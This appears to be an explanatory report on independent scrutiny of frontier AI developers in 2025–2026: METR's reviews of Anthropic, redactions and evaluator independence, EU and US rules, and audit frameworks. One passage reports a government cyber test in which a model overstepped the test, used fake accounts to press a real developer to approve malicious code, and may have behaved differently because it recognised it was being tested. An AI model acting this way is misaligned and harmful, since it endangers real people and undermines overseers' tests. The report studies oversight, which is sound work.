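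In April 2025, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) published a ranking of AI governance priorities by civil society organisations. Mandatory, independent third-party audits of general-purpose AI came second, behind legally binding "red lines" prohibiting certain AI systems. This is the clearest support for audits that developers do not control, but it comes from campaigning and public-interest groups, not a survey of experts.

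The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not settle how much experts support third-party audits. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' responses. Its 272 experts judged how severe various risks were, who was vulnerable to them and who should take responsibility. It did not ask them which measures would work or which ones developers or governments should adopt, and it recommends a separate Delphi study on those questions.

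## How well did outside scrutiny in 2025 and 2026 meet the six requirements?

By late 2026, outside reviewers could see much more of what happened inside one leading developer, Anthropic, but the company still controlled how much they could publish. The evidence comes mainly from two reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", up from "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR then reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities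 rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The table compares the terms of the two reviews.

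| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR used | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use; about 15 staff interviews; the private Risk Report |
| People and time | Three contributors; duration unknown | About 2.5 full-time staff, 12 August to 29 October |
| Payment | Unknown | None, but Anthropic supplied free tokens |
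| Who chose the scope | Unknown | Unknown, but Anthropic dropped one planned check |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What the public did not see | Nothing cut from the review, but some examples in the internal Risk Report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### The October review

Jurkovic and colleagues had little access for the October review. They worked only from Anthropic's account of its models, whereas the ASPIRE paper recommended that scrutinizers work with the models themselves. Still, the internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

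A reviewer who relies on a developer's report will also miss whatever the developer missed. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters) for chemical and biological risks. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so an outsider reading its previous reports could hardly have found it.

The reviewers showed a searching attitude towards Anthropic's argument, but they could not try to break the models themselves. An earlier review shows why it matters both to question the argument and to test the models. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and loosely worded to reveal much about risk anyway. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion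 that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key domains.

Proportionality was poor. The question concerned catastrophic harm, and Anthropic had just raised its own estimate of the risk, yet Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". The review appeared 67 days after the public Risk Report, but how long the reviewers had and how much work they did are unknown, so nobody can judge whether their resources were adequate.

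On independence, Anthropic decided what the reviewers saw and could have stopped them from publishing. It used neither its veto nor its right to redact. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor changes to wording, clarity and method but changed no conclusions. This is reassuring about this review, but the arrangement could still weaken independence, because reviewers who know that a company holds a veto may write more cautiously from the start. The review's statement on scope and access does not name who chose the section or who paid.

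The review probably met the expertise requirement best. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff can compare developers. But three people from one organisation are a narrow group by the standards of the ASPIRE paper, which called for many disciplines and institutions.

### Who controls the results?

METR reviewed the August report on misalignment under terms that Anthropic was already replacing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept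 the right to require some redactions.

The November assessment tested that right, because Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

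Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of what makes research faster could help rivals speed up too, and a faster race could leave less time for safety work. But Anthropic also benefits commercially when its rivals know less, and no outsider could overrule its decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR objects that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which is the kind of pressure the ASPIRE paper's independence requirement should prevent.

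Access to private material improved what the public learned. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and confidential versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The confidential version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

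The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

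Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. This decision affected both the choice of questions and the control of access, which the ASPIRE paper treats as separate threats to independence.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough even with better terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. During the November assessment, one team member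 received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that these ties have not made METR lenient. The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company or depend on it financially or operationally, yet the METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace and so depends on it in some practical ways.

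### Testing before release

The ASPIRE paper's six-month minimum did not become normal practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR, which also tested o3 before release, cautioned that it had relatively little time to do so.

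Some later reviews were longer, but none of them assessed a specific model awaiting release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent one month studying the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. The November assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and examined the company's rate of progress.

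These reviews covered developers' own use of new models before selling them, which a minimum period before release would miss. "Frontier AI Regulation" had already warned that harm could begin at that stage. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look more promising than checks on one model at release. Regular reviews could find risks from internal use, but they would not guarantee that anyone outside the company had examined a particular model before its public release.

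### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce that Britain set up in 2023, provides the kind of government expertise that the ASPIRE paper called for. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues in models before release and that developers then fixed them. These are useful examples of outside scrutiny making a product safer, because the ASPIRE paper had relied mostly on failures in other industries.

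The institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 revealed a more serious problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers used the model without its usual cyber safeguards and deliberately left its internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

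The institute published its own findings and later investigated the causes separately from Anthropic. Both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed over why newer models behaved better. The models could have been trained better, or they could have realised they were being tested. If Anthropic alone had investigated, the public would have had only its interpretation, even though the evidence supports at least one other.

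The incident also exposed a weakness in the institute's methods. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time, a practice the institute has since changed. Scrutinizers who remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do need expertise in containing the model as well as testing it.

### What the rules require

European rules come closer to requiring outside scrutiny than the American laws described below. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models.

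The developer selects the evaluators. It can go without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it allows a developer to avoid outside scrutiny because of that shortage. Developers that do not sign can try to show compliance with the Act in other ways.

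The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer has no say in choosing the experts, so this power meets the independence requirement better than the Code does. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, and developers can release a model without waiting for an evaluation.

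The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and models built solely for scientific research. It also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This could leave a gap in the period in which scrutiny should begin, according to "Frontier AI Regulation". The Commission may also depend on some of the same experts as the companies, since METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees these rules.

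California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which "Frontier AI Regulation" had suggested as a rough threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers their approach to third-party assessment. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, and developers that do can choose their own. Smaller developers have fewer duties, and all developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

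New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 subject to agreed amendments, similarly relies on published frameworks and disclosure. Anthropic and other companies have also promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but this pledge does not give any particular evaluator a right of access.

### Auditors or scientists?

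"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes a more formal system than ASPIRE. Auditors would check developers' claims against confidential information. They would also examine whole organisations, including computing hardware, internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, all of which a test of one model can miss.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper recommends level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and level 2 for the leading developers in the near term. Level 2 audits use more confidential information, rely less on company statements and take a broader view of risk. Levels 3 and 4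 are not yet feasible.

The levels help explain why two METR reviews of Anthropic deserve different degrees of trust. In October METR relied on a document Anthropic had written, while in November it could compare internal data with staff interviews. The November review was closer to level 2 in access, although it covered one question rather than the company's risks as a whole. Neither review could rule out deception. METR had said that the practices it used in its 2025 review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

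An audit's conclusions can quickly go out of date. The October review's conclusion about risk, for example, applied to a date three months before the review appeared. To address this problem, "Frontier AI Auditing" recommends combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring and fresh checks after major changes, and having findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. The ASPIRE paper also calls for scrutiny throughout a model's life, but it has no equivalent rule for withdrawing old findings.

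In 2025, GovAI researchers proposed a narrower kind of audit, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to create costs, security risks and possible damage to the company's reputation. They offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for choosing reviewers, gathering evidence, disclosing findings and acting on them. Such a review would detect broken commitments, but a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

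The ASPIRE paper described scrutinizers as more like scientists than auditors, and some evaluators still prefer that model. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argued in a personal capacity in September 2026 that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra therefore wants investigators to form hypotheses, look for new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

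The two approaches overlap. "Frontier AI Auditing" would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when problems emerge. METR's work on Anthropic required both approaches. Checking a claim against the records revealed the miscounted survey response, while estimating how much AI had accelerated research required interpreting evidence that METR acknowledges could plausibly be read in several ways.

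They differ more over what the public should see. Cotra wants outsiders to be able to judge the evidence themselves, while "Frontier AI Auditing" accepts that the public may receive a summary or redacted report if boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full one. Cotra also notes that competitors learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents. Redactions that stop competitors from copying faster research methods could therefore also stop them from copying better safety methods. A regulator with the full report could check the redactions, but competitors still couldn't learn from the redacted material.

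"Frontier AI Auditing" shares several authors with the 2023 papers, including Anderljung, Bucknall and Trager. This is evidence of continuity among researchers, but it does not prove that the ASPIRE paper influenced Anthropic's terms for METR or the European and American rules.
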